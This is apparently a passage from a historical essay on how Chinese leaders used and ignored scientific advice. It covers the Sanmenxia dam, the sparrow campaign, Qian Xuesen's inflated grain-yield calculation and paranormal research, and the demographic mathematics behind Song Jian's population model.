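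The Politburo approved the plan in May 1955, and the National People's Congress passed it unanimously in July. A year later the government raised the design level to 360 metres, which meant moving 900,000 people. Work began on 13 April 1957, and more than 70 experts met to discuss the design only in June.

Huang Wanli, a professor at Tsinghua University, had studied engineering, meteorology and geology in America and had walked some 3,000 kilometres surveying Chinese rivers. He argued that the planners were considering the amount of water in the river and neglecting its silt. A reservoir slows a river, so silt settles, much of it where the river enters the reservoir. This raises the riverbed and slows the water behind it, so the deposit extends upstream. At Sanmenxia it would spread toward Tongguan, where the Yellow River narrows from more than ten kilometres to less than one just after the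 Wei River joins it. A higher bed at Tongguan backs up the Wei, which flows past Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province. Huang asked the others at the meeting why they objected to silt building up below the dam but accepted it above. He did not believe that soil conservation would solve the problem.

If the government insisted on building the dam, Huang wanted it to leave outlets open at the base so the river could flush the silt through. He recalled in an interview with Dai (1994), in *Never Dam the Three Gorges*, that everyone except the Soviet experts agreed. Another engineer, Wen Shanzhang, proposed a lower dam with a water level of 335 metres, which would also let silt through and would displace fewer than 150,000 people.

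Huang was the only expert who opposed building any dam at Sanmenxia, but Shang counts twelve participants who openly opposed the official proposal. Probe International (2003), a Canadian environmental group, describes Huang as alone among the experts, and the water ministry's journal reported only that a great majority had approved the proposal. The State Council accepted a design with the outlets, but the builders then plugged them with concrete on Soviet advice.

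Huang's warning came true quickly. The reservoir began to fill in September 1960. By March 1962 about 1.63 billion tonnes of silt had entered it, and 94 per cent had stayed. The river at Tongguan had risen by more than four metres, and silt had settled as far as 187 kilometres upstream of the dam. In the autumn of 1961 the Wei flooded about 17,000 hectares of farmland and surrounded 5,000 people. By October 1964 the reservoir had lost about two-fifths of its capacity below the 335-metre level. Shaanxi's officials appealed to Mao, who told Zhou, "If nothing works, then just blow up the dam."

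Zhou had it rebuilt instead. Between 1965 and 1968 engineers dug two tunnels around the dam and turned four of its turbine pipes into silt channels. This doubled the flow the dam could release, but a fifth of the incoming silt still stayed in the reservoir. In a second reconstruction, begun in 1969, they reopened eight of the plugged outlets, and the river at Tongguan fell by two metres. Since 1974 the dam's operators have stored fairly clear water in the dry months and let the muddy summer floods through. By 1978 the dam could generate 250,000 kilowatts, compared with 1.16 million in the original design. Zhang Chuncheng points out that the rebuilt dam has still been useful against floods and ice jams.

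Wang Peiqiong disputes that the original decision was a blunder. He says the planners knew about the silt, because Chinese and foreign engineers had warned about it since 1922. In his account, they weighed the danger and prepared a remedy, which failed because nobody can fully predict the future. He is right that the leaders did not simply overlook the problem. The engineer Song Lianzeng gave a similar account in The Christian Science Monitor's *'China's sorrow' turning to joy*, saying that the Chinese knew about the silt but the Soviets promised that the dam would last at least fifty years, and "We believed them." But the leaders needed the forecast for soil conservation to be right, and they accepted it even though both Huang and the Soviet engineers pointed out at the time that it was the weak point of the plan.

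They may also have needed it to generate electricity. Ding (2024) finds in *Silt and Hydroelectricity* that electricity was the principal element of the design, although the Party announced flood control as the main purpose. A low dam that let the silt through would have produced much less power.

### The sparrows

Mao decided on the campaign against sparrows in 1955, after farmers reported that the birds were eating their crops. A draft plan for agriculture, adopted in January 1956, called for eliminating rats, sparrows, flies and mosquitoes within twelve years. Supporters estimated that each sparrow ate about two kilograms of grain a year. By that estimate, killing a billion sparrows would save two million tonnes a year, but the calculation left out the insects that the sparrows would have eaten.

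As early as the autumn of 1956, Zhu Xi, a pioneer of cell biology in China, and several colleagues publicly opposed classifying sparrows as pests. Zhou Jianren, a vice-minister of education, replied in January 1957 that sparrows were undoubtedly pests. He also made the dispute over what the birds eat a matter of political courage, writing that the idea of a balance in nature made people afraid to transform it.

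China's leading ornithologist, Tso-hsin Cheng, took a more cautious position. He had written in the *People's Daily* in 1956 about the harm sparrows did and how to eliminate them. But when he examined the contents of sparrows' stomachs, he found that their diet changed with the seasons. They ate grain around the harvest and fed insects to their chicks in the breeding season. He concluded that the harm sparrows did varied by place and season, and that the policy should reflect this.

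The government ignored these reservations. In 1958 schoolchildren knocked down nests while neighbours beat gongs to keep the sparrows in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. Estimates of the number killed that year range from 200 million to two billion. More than 2,000 scientists and staff of the Academy of Sciences joined in, as did Qian Xuesen. By the spring of 1959 insects had stripped the trees along many city streets. Harvests also fell, though drought, floods and the Great Leap's other policies make it hard to tell how much of the decline came from killing sparrows. Economists estimated in 2025 that the campaign accounted for nearly 20 per cent of the crop losses and about two million deaths in the famine.

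Mao still defended the campaign on 10 July 1959, when he complained that people were relaxing it. Zhu and several physiologists then asked again for the sparrow's "rehabilitation", borrowing the Party's word for clearing a person's name. This time they had the support of Zhang Jingfu, the Academy's Party secretary, who put their views and those of foreign scientists into a report dated 27 November. Hu Qiaomu, one of Mao's secretaries, passed it on. Two days later Mao ordered it distributed to his colleagues, and on 18 March 1960 he told the country to stop killing sparrows and kill bedbugs instead.

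The scientists had succeeded, but late. Mao gave his order only two weeks after the Academy set up a group to study the sparrow's harms and benefits, without waiting for its results. The damage in the fields and cities had probably made him willing to accept an argument he had been able to ignore in 1956, and the report gave him a respectable explanation for what had gone wrong.

### Why the sparrows did better than the professors

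In all three cases, the scientists seem to have spoken too late to shape the leaders' initial beliefs. Ma's article came four months after Mao had said much the same thing. Huang spoke two years after the Politburo had approved the dam, and the biologists first objected after the sparrow had entered a national plan. Deng Zihui reached Mao before the decision on the dam and won a delay, but he was a Party official and argued mainly about money and resettlement.

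The content test is misleading for Sanmenxia. The rebuilt dam has the open outlets that Huang wanted and the low water level that Wen wanted, but this doesn't show that the leaders had listened to them, because any engineer faced with a reservoir full of silt would have thought of letting it out. The leaders learned from the silting itself. The evidence that the scientists' advice influenced Mao is somewhat better for the sparrows, because he endorsed their report within two days and then did what they had asked.

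Leaders heard rival experts in these disputes, but not on equal terms. Shang mentions that an American delegation had recommended another site for the dam, and that many Chinese hydrologists agreed but did not dare to support Americans against the Soviet Union. Zhang Guangdou, one of the dam's chief engineers, later told an interviewer for Probe International (2004) that Sanmenxia was a mistake but that the Chinese side had to heed the Soviet experts. This account is convenient for Zhang, since Shang says he led the work when the builders plugged the outlets. But it has some basis, because Zhang had written in 1950 that silt would easily fill a flood-control reservoir.

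Mao's beliefs also varied in how long they lasted. He changed his mind about population at least twice between 1957 and 1960, and no scientist appears to have caused either change. He kept his view of sparrows through more than three years of objections, but gave it up after the damage and the report. He was willing to destroy the dam within four years of its completion. He could therefore give up a technical belief when the harm became obvious, but argument alone rarely persuaded him.

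A sponsor helped a scientist only if he was willing to argue the scientist's case himself. Ma was a friend of Zhou Enlai, and Huang's father was a senior ally of the Party, but the leaders still did not accept either man's arguments. Shaanxi's officials did better than Huang because they spoke for a province that would lose its farmland. When Zhou visited the dam site in 1958, he asked why the charts did not show the 335-metre option. Xi Zhongxun, a senior official from Shaanxi and the father of Xi Jinping, then proposed the compromise that limited the water level to 340 metres in practice. This reduced the number of people the government moved for the reservoir from 900,000 to a little over 300,000.

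Giving up the sparrow was also much easier for Mao than giving up the dam. He could replace the sparrow with another pest and still have a campaign against four pests. By June 1957 the dam already had Soviet designers, unanimous approval from the legislature and a construction site.

The political climate made this worse. The Party had invited criticism earlier in 1957, but in June it began punishing the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign. Official figures cited by the writer Shao Yanxiang put the number of people labelled rightists at more than 530,000, about a tenth of China's estimated five million intellectuals. Huang was labelled a rightist too, but the dam may not have been the main charge against him. Dai (2001) attributes his denunciation to his criticism of Communist rule, and Huang remembered getting into trouble for defending theory against people who used "reality" as an excuse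 for ignorance. White (2016) writes in *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* that the Party also branded advocates of family planning as rightists, though Ma escaped the label.

After this, experts had a strong reason to hide their doubts, so their agreement was much weaker evidence that a plan would work. A week before the June meeting on Sanmenxia, the hydrologist Li Fudu was recommending small dams. At the meeting he supported the large one, and Shang thinks his speech was crucial. Li may have sincerely changed his mind, but nobody in the government could be sure.

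Overruling scientists also affected which experts were available later. Haggart (2002) contrasts Huang's career with that of Zhang Guangdou, who went on to help design the Three Gorges dam and at 90 won China's richest engineering prize. When the government assessed that dam in the 1980s, Huang warned that gravel would block Chongqing's harbour, and he complained in 1993 that he had never had a chance to speak out. Zhu Xi was attacked even though he had won his argument and Mao had reprieved the sparrows in 1960. He died in 1962, and during the Cultural Revolution Red Guards accused him of having opposed Mao and dug up his bones.

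## Qian Xuesen outside his field: grain yields and paranormal powers

By 1958 Qian Xuesen was China's best-known scientist, and the Anti-Rightist Campaign had taught his colleagues to be careful about disagreeing with anyone important. He twice endorsed claims outside rocketry that were badly wrong. In June 1958 he calculated that a field could produce more than twenty times as much grain as some already wildly exaggerated harvest reports. From about 1980 he defended research on children who supposedly read with their ears. Leaders had trusted Qian on missiles partly because so few people could check what he told them, and the same trust could have led them to believe these claims too.

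### The sunlight calculation

Chinese farmers measure grain in jin (half a kilogram) and land in mu (about 667 square metres). In the late 1950s, an ordinary harvest was a few hundred jin per mu. Science for the People's *Agriculture in China*, an eyewitness account, gives 400 jin a year for the advanced cooperatives of Xigou, and a little over 600 after the area's cooperatives merged into a commune in 1958.

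By then, newspapers were printing much larger numbers. Wu Xiaobo (2009), in an essay urging Qian to apologise, reports that Suiping county in Henan announced 2,105 jin of wheat per mu on 8 June 1958 and about 3,500 on 12 June. Qian's article, titled with a question about how much grain a mu would produce, appeared in *China Youth Daily* on 16 June. He evidently took the inflated records as genuine, because he built on them, comparing his own figure with a present yield of two or three thousand jin.

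Plants need energy from sunlight to grow, so the sunlight that falls on a field limits its yield. Qian assumed that 30 per cent of a year's sunlight was available to the crop, that the crop turned 30 per cent of this into plant matter, and that a fifth of the plant matter was edible grain. On these assumptions, 1.8 per cent of the sunlight becomes food. He concluded that a mu could yield more than 40,000 jin.

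The percentages do not produce a yield of 40,000 jin of grain per mu. If 1.8 per cent of the sunlight's energy ended up in grain, that yield would require about 900 watts of sunlight per square metre, day and night, all year. That is roughly the strength of clear midday sunshine in summer.

Qian set out a more careful version in the magazine *Knowledge Is Power*, in an article whose subtitle said that 10,000 jin per mu was not a problem. He first estimated that, under permanently clear skies, a mu would produce 940,000 jin a year if plants converted all the sunlight into carbohydrate. He then allowed for cloud, the length of the warm season, the efficiency of leaves and the share of the plant that is grain. The table shows his steps beside a version with more realistic figures. The steps are in a slightly different order, which does not affect the result.

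| Step | Qian's assumption | Jin per mu | Realistic assumption | Jin per mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year's sunlight, as carbohydrate | Clear skies all year | 940,000 | Chinese average, cloud included | 420,000 |
| Cloud | Takes a quarter | 705,000 | Already counted | 420,000 |
| Growing season | Two-thirds of the light | 470,000 | The same | 280,000 |
| Light the plant stores | One-sixth | 78,000 | 1 per cent | 2,800 |
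| Share that is grain | Half | 39,000 | The same | 1,400 |

His final figure is 28 times too high, mostly because he overestimated how efficiently plants turn sunlight into food. Plants can't use the infrared half of sunlight. Leaves reflect some of the rest, photosynthesis loses most of the energy they absorb, and the plant burns part of its sugar to stay alive. Plant physiologists estimate that crops such as wheat and rice could in theory store at most about 5 per cent of the energy in sunlight, and a good crop stores 1 or 2 per cent over a season. Even at the theoretical limit, Qian's field would yield about 7,000 jin, less than a fifth of what he promised.

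His starting figure for sunlight was also about double what it should have been. It is close to the amount that reaches the top of the atmosphere, before air and cloud weaken it. His other assumptions caused less error. Assuming that grain makes up half of the plant is reasonable for modern short-stemmed varieties but generous for the taller plants of 1958, and the one-fifth share he used in the newspaper was cautious. A growing season of two-thirds of the year suits southern China better than the north.

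In her 1995 biography, Iris Chang quotes Qian as writing that yields could keep rising so long as farmers had the necessary water, fertiliser and other conditions. But a harvest of 39,000 jin per mu is 29 kilograms of grain from each square metre, and it would remove roughly 300 kilograms of nitrogen from every mu. China made very little fertiliser at the time, so farmers could not have had enough for such a harvest.

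### Whether the newspapers misused him

Some of Qian's defenders blame the editors. Dylan Levi King writes in Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* that Qian had written a longer article about what farming might achieve in ten years, including forecasts of weather control, algae farming and fuel from crops. King says major newspapers took a line from it about productivity not having reached its ideal peak and used that line to make officials enforce the Great Leap more ruthlessly.

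The editors may well have dropped Qian's conditions from the newspaper piece, but the argument was his. Chang also describes a magazine article and a shorter version for young readers. Careless cutting could explain why the percentages in the shorter version do not add up, but it can't explain the article in *Knowledge Is Power*, where Qian goes through the whole calculation and arrives at nearly the same yield. A Chinese journalist also told Chang in the 1990s that Qian still considered his 1958 article scientifically sound.

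It is much harder to say why he made it. In April 1958 he had published a self-criticism in the *People's Daily*, confessing that bourgeois arrogance had made him doubt whether uneducated workers could build missiles. That December the Party invited him to join. Chang's interviewees suggested fear, flattery and sincere enthusiasm as motives, but she did not claim to know. Most of them were anonymous, and many were angry with Qian, so their guesses deserve some caution. The publisher of the 2011 translation cut nearly the whole chapter, so readers in mainland China could not judge these guesses for themselves.

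### What Mao took from the article

The evidence that the article reached Mao comes mainly from Li Rui, one of his secretaries. On the night of 11 July 1959, during a leadership conference at Lushan, Mao talked with Li and a few others about what had gone wrong. Wu Xiaobo quotes Mao as saying that the spirit of daring to think and act had peaked at a Party congress session the year before. Mao also mentioned Qian Xuesen's article and the good news that kept arriving, and said that because of all this he "of course" began to have wild ideas. Chang quotes Li as later writing that Mao believed what a famous scientist had said and for a while worried about having too much food.

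This is fairly good evidence that Mao knew the article and remembered it a year later. Li became a critic of Mao and had no obvious reason to invent an excuse for him. But Mao himself had a reason to make an excuse. By July 1959 he had to explain why he, a farmer's son, had believed in such harvests, and trusting a great scientist was a respectable reason. He also mentioned the article alongside two other influences, both of which would have encouraged him without it. Luo Pinghan, a Party historian whom Wu quotes, goes further and claims that Mao half doubted the record yields until a scientist argued for them from first principles. That is plausible, but the remark at Lushan doesn't establish it.

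Qian's articles cannot have caused the Great Leap or Suiping's first record. The congress session that launched the campaign met in May, a month before he wrote, and Suiping had already announced its record. Wu points out that the claims then jumped from thousands of jin per mu to tens of thousands, and he thinks Qian's articles supplied the scientific backing. But Zhao Shengzhong's study of Great Leap statistics finds that the campaign had to succeed for political reasons, so statistics offices obeyed Party officials and fabricated one record after another. A county that had seen its neighbour praised for 3,500 jin would have had reason to announce more even without Qian's articles.

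At the end of 1958 the state news agency announced a national harvest of 425 billion kilograms. This was roughly double the real total, since Yang Jisheng's figures put grain output for 1957–58 at about 195 billion. Wu is wrong to call it almost ten times the previous year's harvest. The state took grain from the villages as if the announced total were real, including food and seed that the peasants needed. The physicist and historian Xu Liangying told Chang that Qian's article had a terrible influence on Mao and certainly contributed to the famine.

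Xu's charge goes beyond the evidence. If Qian had shaped farm policy, some part of the policy should depend on his reasoning, and no part obviously does. Mao's most eccentric idea of those months was to plant a third of the land with crops and a third with flowers and leave the rest fallow. For that he needed only to believe in a huge surplus, and he was already getting that belief from the harvest reports.

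Qian probably mattered most because nobody contradicted him. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi, who later went into exile, wrote that Qian's calculation of grain yields was completely wrong but that nobody had the authority or freedom to criticise it, even on grounds of physics. Any agronomist could have explained to Mao how leaves use sunlight, and most peasants could have told him how much grain a mu produces, but after 1957 both had good reasons to keep quiet.

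Mao did not believe in the record yields for long. In *Intra Party Correspondence*, a letter of 29 April 1959, Mao (1959) told rural officials to ignore targets set from above and plan by what was practically possible. His example of an actual yield was 300 jin per mu. Qian had not retracted anything by then, so the real harvest presumably changed Mao's mind. Mao kept defending the Great Leap, which suggests that his commitment to it had never depended on Qian's numbers.

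On this evidence, Qian mostly justified what Mao already wanted to believe. He may also have made Mao more confident for some months in 1958, when officials were deciding how much grain to take, and that alone would have been harmful. But the evidence for even this much influence is one private conversation and one secretary's opinion.

### Children who read with their ears

The second episode began late in 1978, when scientists tested Tang Yu, a twelve-year-old boy in Sichuan who said he could read writing on paper held near his ear. Newspapers took up the story, children elsewhere in the country claimed similar abilities, and a provincial leader, Yang Chao, said he believed the boy. On 5 May 1979 the *People's Daily* denounced the claims as quackery.

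Two histories cover what followed. In *Body Cultivation in Contemporary China* (2006), the anthropologist David Palmer treats it as part of a much larger religious revival. Zha and McConnell wrote *Parapsychology in the People's Republic of China* (1991) as believers. Zha had tested children as a student and thought their powers were genuine. Their article is unreliable about the powers but still useful for understanding the politics, especially where they report something that hurts their own side.

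The *People's Daily* did not stop the research. *Nature Journal*, a Shanghai science monthly unconnected to the British *Nature*, published studies reporting that 40 to 63 per cent of children aged about ten had some paranormal ability. These rates should have worried the editors more, since people would almost certainly have noticed such a common ability before 1979. In a typical test, a child tried to identify a Chinese character sealed in a box or envelope.

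Qian visited the journal in June 1980 to show his support. He wanted scientists to study the paranormal reports together with traditional Chinese medicine and qigong, breathing and meditation exercises that supposedly control a vital energy called qi. He called the combined field somatic science, or the science of the human body, and gave it the same rank as the natural sciences, the social sciences and mathematics. In 1983 he predicted that a breakthrough in it would change humanity far more profoundly than relativity and quantum theory had.

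Qian rarely ran formal experiments, but he watched many demonstrations. He also said that a qigong master had once knocked him down from a distance at his request. According to Zha and McConnell, such displays also convinced other senior scientists, including the nuclear physicist Wang Ganchang.

Yu Guangyuan, a social scientist who held several senior posts in research administration, led the opposition from 1981. He argued that the claims contradicted both Marxism and the known laws of science, and that investigators in China and abroad had exposed many such performances as fraud. His children and secretary had seen demonstrations and were convinced, but Yu refused to go because he thought a conjuror might fool him too. Zha and McConnell think this was closed-minded, and they are right that a theory can't rule out an observation. But Yu's worry about conjurors was reasonable, because training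 in physics does not teach anyone to catch sleight of hand.

### The compromise of 1982

In February 1982 the Academy of Sciences gathered 4,000 scholars in Beijing to criticise the research and call for strictly controlled trials. The national science commission arranged a joint test for April. The two camps quarrelled over its design, and some sceptics walked out before it began. The rest watched mostly failed attempts. Only one performer, a young man named Zhang Baosheng, produced strongly positive results.

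Palmer records that scientists from several leading universities tested some of the performers that year and declared their powers proven. Zha and McConnell concede that the joint results were mostly negative, and their concession deserves more weight because they wanted positive results. They also admit that some people who later studied Zhang suspected him of cheating when he could not succeed honestly in front of important guests.

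Both camps then appealed to the Party. Yu wanted it to ban the subject. Qian wrote to the Central Propaganda Department to ask it to protect the freedom of science, and swore by the spirit of the Party that the phenomena were real science. This was a serious political guarantee for a Party member to give, but it added nothing to the experimental evidence. The department forwarded his letter to the Central Committee.

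Hu Yaobang, then the Party's general secretary, announced on 13 May 1982 that paranormal powers were not an accepted subject of scientific research. The media were not to promote the experiments or comment on them until there was firm proof. A small group of scholars could continue their work and publish a bulletin for restricted circulation. Palmer gives the policy's later slogan as "no criticism, no promotion, no debate".

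Zha and McConnell say that Hu ruled for Yu and made a concession to Qian, while Palmer says that Qian's intervention won official permission for the research. Yu did better on paper, but the ban on comment helped Qian in practice because it also silenced the critics. *Nature Journal* stopped printing paranormal research, and *Knowledge Is Power* broke off a long series by Yu against it.

Hu heard both sides and treated the powers as unproven. Qian asked him to let the research continue, and Hu allowed it on a small scale. Nothing in this decision suggests that Hu had come to believe in reading by ear. Qian's request may not have been the only reason for it, since the Propaganda Department had already issued a similar instruction in April. Hu seems to have been keeping the peace between two eminent men on a question he did not much want to decide.

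### Soldiers and healers

Qian had already found a safer place for the research in the military, where Yu's allies had almost no power. In late 1981 he and Zhang Zhenhuan, a general who ran the commission for defence science, had set up a programme at the 507 Institute, a space medicine centre that had little to do after China postponed its first plans for astronauts. The institute later housed Zhang Baosheng and gave him a car, special meals and a video recorder. In 1987 its superiors awarded a prize to a film that supposedly showed him passing a pill through glass.

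General Zhang is the person Qian is most likely to have persuaded. He backed open discussion of paranormal powers after Qian appealed for support, and he became the field's main sponsor, arranging demonstrations for national leaders. But he was not a top leader, and he may already have been sympathetic.

More senior people did come to believe, or at least said they did. In 1987 Hu Qiaomu, the former secretary who had passed the report on sparrows to Mao, called on every unit in society to study qigong. He openly mocked the 1982 rule against publicity. Xi Zhongxun, the father of Xi Jinping, became honorary chairman of an international society for medical qigong. Deng Xiaoping was rumoured to have asked for videotapes of a healer's lectures.

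Leaders seem to have been persuaded of qigong's value more by feeling better after treatment than by Qian's arguments for somatic science. Zha and McConnell, who admired Qian and rated his influence highly, write that the researchers first tried demonstrations on the leaders, then found that it worked better to have qigong masters look after their health. The leaders' interest in qigong also began long before Qian's. Palmer writes that Party officials had sponsored it as a cheap therapy since the early 1950s, and that the man who gave it its modern name treated several of the country's top leaders.

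Qian added the promise that qigong would become a Chinese science. Palmer's *Qigong Fever* (2007) describes senior Party leaders promoting qigong as a uniquely Chinese healing tradition and the start of a scientific revolution, which is close to what Qian had been saying. This similarity is the best evidence that his ideas reached top leaders, but it is only a similarity in language, and national pride made that language attractive to people who had never studied the experiments.

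In 1986 Qian became chair of the national association for science and technology and soon used the post to promote somatic science. The next year he recommended a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University. They reported that a qigong master named Yan Xin had altered chemical samples without touching them. Qian wrote that they had "indisputably proved" the effect and that the journal should publish the paper at once. Yan became a celebrity and drew audiences of up to 20,000 to lectures that supposedly healed the sick. Some people speculated that masters like him could deflect ballistic missiles.

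### How official tolerance ended

In 1988 members of the Academy of Sciences invited an American committee of sceptics to test the claims. Qigong organisations chose the performers, and the committee watched fifteen demonstrations, none of which met its criteria. The press reported more cases of fraud and of psychological breakdown among practitioners, and in October 1989 the government began to license qigong masters and tax their organisations.

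It did not shut them down. Palmer writes that even after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, some leaders saw qigong as a substitute faith that would keep people's minds off politics. Their tolerance is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. They also remained tolerant after the failed tests of 1982 and 1988, which suggests that their tolerance had never depended on the experiments.

The decisive changes in the mid-1990s were political and personal. General Zhang died in March 1994, and opponents he had held off for years started a public campaign against the qigong movement. Sima Nan, a former qigong master, attacked it on television throughout 1995, and the head of the Academy of Sciences joined in. The largest qigong organisation by then claimed 30 million followers, and the Party was wary of rivals. The government withdrew recognition from many groups in 1996. It turned to outright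 repression in 1999, after 10,000 members of Falun Gong, a movement that had grown out of qigong, protested around the Party's headquarters.

Qian lived through all of this. China News Service (1991) reported that in April he was still defending paranormal abilities and calling for somatic science to study the body as an open, complex system, an idea from his systems theory. That October the state gave him its highest scientific honour. His standing remained as high as ever, but somatic science lost its protection within three years of General Zhang's death. The general's position had evidently done more to keep critics away than any belief Qian had instilled in the leadership.

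### Borrowed authority

Trusting an expert outside his own subject can be reasonable. Someone who has solved hard problems in one field is more likely than most people to talk sense about another, and a leader who understands neither has little else to go on. Qian's reputation was also broader than his knowledge. Palmer, for instance, calls him the principal architect of China's nuclear weapons programme, though other physicists did that work. People who believed he had built the bomb would naturally have expected him to understand farming too.

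Qian's method in 1958 was respectable in engineering. An engineer who wants to know how far an engine can improve first calculates the most that physics allows, but also knows from experience where real engines lose energy. Qian knew where rockets lose energy but not where plants do, so he guessed, and that guess accounted for most of the error.

Rocketry would have exposed a mistake as large as the one in Qian's grain figure. When the Dongfeng-2 failed in 1962, everyone at the launch site could see it, and Qian had to find out why. The harvest should have tested the grain figure in the same way, but officials were falsifying harvest reports. The paranormal performers gave their most impressive demonstrations to leaders, under loose controls, and the military institute kept outside researchers away from its star subject. In both cases, Qian and anyone who relied on him kept seeing what looked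 like confirmation.

His colleagues saw the difference and mostly said nothing to him. Former students from Caltech remembered him dismissing as rubbish anything that nobody could prove or express mathematically. Chang interviewed one of them, Milton Van Dyke, by then a Stanford professor, who had met Qian in a hotel around 1980. Qian wrote something on paper, held it up to his head and explained that a little boy could hear what was written on it. Van Dyke nearly asked whether there were any magicians in Beijing, but decided against it.

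## Song Jian's population model and its arithmetic

About twenty years after Qian Xuesen published his grain yields, his protégé Song Jian calculated that China could have more than four billion people by 2080. Song's mathematics was much better than Qian's, and most of it was sound. The problems were one of his inputs and what he wanted the government to do with the result.

### A beer in Twente

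In the popular version, the story begins in Helsinki in 1978, at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, an association of control engineers. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, Song was on his first visit to the West and had a beer there with the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder, who told him about *The Limits to Growth*. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, an international think tank, used a computer model to argue that growing population and industry would exhaust the world's resources.

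Olsder also remembers the beer, but places it in the Netherlands in 1975, three years earlier. According to his account, which Waning reports in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, a Chinese delegation arrived unannounced at Twente University of Technology that spring. Huibert Kwakernaak, the professor who should have received the visitors, was away, so Olsder, who had just finished his doctorate, looked after Song. After a while they ran out of conversation and went to the campus bar, where Olsder described his group's study of population growth. Song was interested at once. The two met again in Helsinki in 1978 and in Budapest six years later.

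Olsder was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier, and he connected them with the one-child policy only in 2008, when a journalist called him about Greenhalgh's book on the subject. But his memory is consistent with the documents, since he and Kwakernaak both wrote papers on population control in 1975 and so had work on the subject to discuss in the bar that spring. This also explains why some accounts name Olsder as Song's source and others name Kwakernaak.

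### How much came from the Club of Rome

Greenhalgh, who credits Song with persuading China's leaders, argues that the core ideas of the one-child policy came from Western science, particularly the Club of Rome's writing of the early 1970s (Greenhalgh 2003). In *Missile Science, Population Science*, she says that Song "boldly and arbitrarily" modified that work.

In *Pixie Dust and Legends* (2022), Ugo Bardi calls the connection a legend. Bardi, an Italian chemist, has co-edited a report to the Club of Rome, so he has an interest in clearing the Club's name, but he did check the Helsinki proceedings, which list 294 papers. He found no session on population, no speaker from the Club and no paper by Song. Some of those who wrote *The Limits to Growth* told him they hadn't known the congress took place. He admits that only a few of the papers are online and that some of them may have discussed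 the book. He also says Greenhalgh has no training in this kind of modelling, which is a little unfair, since she thanks two mathematical demographers for discussing the work with her.

Bardi's best argument is about the model itself. *The Limits to Growth* linked population to food, industry, resources and pollution, so a shortage of one thing affected the others. The Song chart that Greenhalgh reprints extrapolates population alone and includes no resources that could run out.

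Olsder's account suggests that both of them are partly right. He says the Club of Rome inspired his group's study, so Song did encounter the Club's worries, secondhand and well before Helsinki. But the study's paper, Olsder and Strijbos's *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, doesn't include food or resources either, and cites only mathematical work. Song could have taken the idea of steering births from it, but not a world model.

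Song also had a British source. Bardi notes that in the passage Greenhalgh quotes from Song, the only work Song mentions is *Blueprint for Survival*, a 1972 manifesto unconnected to the Club. *Blueprint for Survival* recommended that Britain eventually cut its population to about 30 million, roughly half its size at the time. Song's later proposal for China was closer to this recommendation than to anything in the Dutch mathematics.

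### The equations

Song's model keeps track of people by age. Let p(a,t) be the number of people of age a at time t, and μ(a) the death rate at that age. Mimura, Kubo and Kunimatsu (2004), in *Control of Age-Dependent Population Systems*, restate the equations from a book by Song and his colleague Yu Jingyuan. The first is

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −μ(a) p(a,t)

In Song's model, each age group grows a year older every year and loses the people who die, so next year's thirty-year-olds are this year's twenty-nine-year-olds minus the deaths. The model leaves out migration into and out of the country.

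The second equation supplies the babies:

p(0,t) = β(t) ∫ k(a) h(a) p(a,t) da

Here β is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at the birth rates of a given year, and k(a) is the female share of people aged a. The last term, h(a), gives the age pattern of births as shares that add up to 1 over all ages, so if women have a tenth of their children at 25, h(25) is 0.1. The formula separates two things a government might try to change: how many children women have (β) and when they have them (h).

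To make a projection, the programmer replaces the equations with a column of about a hundred numbers, one for each year of age. The computer moves every number down one place, subtracts the deaths, puts the new births at the top, and repeats this for each year. Olsder points out that Song, as a rocket scientist, had computers that could do this much faster than demographers could. Bardi says that pencil and paper would have been enough. That is true for the main conclusion, as the sums below show, but a chart of several century-long curves would have taken weeks by hand.

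The Scottish physician Anderson McKendrick had published a version of the first equation in 1926, and biologists and demographers knew it well. Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, summarises Greenhalgh as saying that Song applied rocket-science formulas to population, which overstates the role of rocketry. Because the equation was well known, Olsder and Strijbos's use of it does not prove that Song copied it from them.

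Control engineers added the idea of treating β, the number of children per woman, as an input that can be set, like the angle of a rocket's fins, to bring the system where they want it. Olsder and Strijbos let their imaginary planner choose the total number of births each year, whereas Song's planner chooses β. This was a large practical difference, because an official can turn a value of β into a rule for each couple.

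### The critical fertility rate

At some value of β, births neither grow nor shrink in the long run. It takes only a few lines to find it.

Suppose that death rates stay the same, and let S(a) be the fraction of newborns who survive to age a. People aged a today were born a years ago, so p(a,t) = B(t − a) S(a), where B is the number of births a year. Putting this into the second equation gives

B(t) = β ∫ k(a) h(a) S(a) B(t − a) da

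So this year's births depend on births a generation ago. If births are the same every year, B cancels from both sides, and what remains is the critical rate:

β_c = 1 / ∫ k(a) h(a) S(a) da

The integral is roughly the chance that a newborn is a girl who will live long enough to have children. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so the female share of births is 0.487. If 94.6 per cent of the girls survive to the usual age of motherhood, which is plausible for China at the time, the chance is 0.487 × 0.946 = 0.461. One divided by 0.461 is 2.17.

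Song and Yu published this value for China in *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*. Mimura and colleagues got 2.052 for Japan in 2000, where almost every girl reached adulthood.

Song and Yu also wrote, incorrectly, that their formula had ended decades of conjecture among demographers. Demographers call the critical rate replacement fertility, and they had been calculating it since before the Second World War. They used the net reproduction rate, the number of daughters who will replace each woman, which equals β divided by β_c. Song and Yu added a proof, in the language of control theory, that the population system is stable below the critical rate.

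"Stable" was a reasonable term for a theorem, but it is misleading in a discussion of policy. Engineers call a system stable if it returns to its resting state after a disturbance. The resting state of a population with too few births is zero, so a country where nobody has children counts as stable.

### Four billion people

In Song's most alarming projection, Chinese women kept having three children each, about the rate of the mid-1970s. That is 1.38 times the replacement rate of 2.17, so each generation would have 38 per cent more births than the one before it. A century contains about 3.7 generations of 27 years. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

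| Children per woman | Births in each generation, relative to the last | Births after a century, for every 100 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.38 | 331 |
| 2.3 | 1.06 | 124 |
| 2.17 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 26 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 6 |

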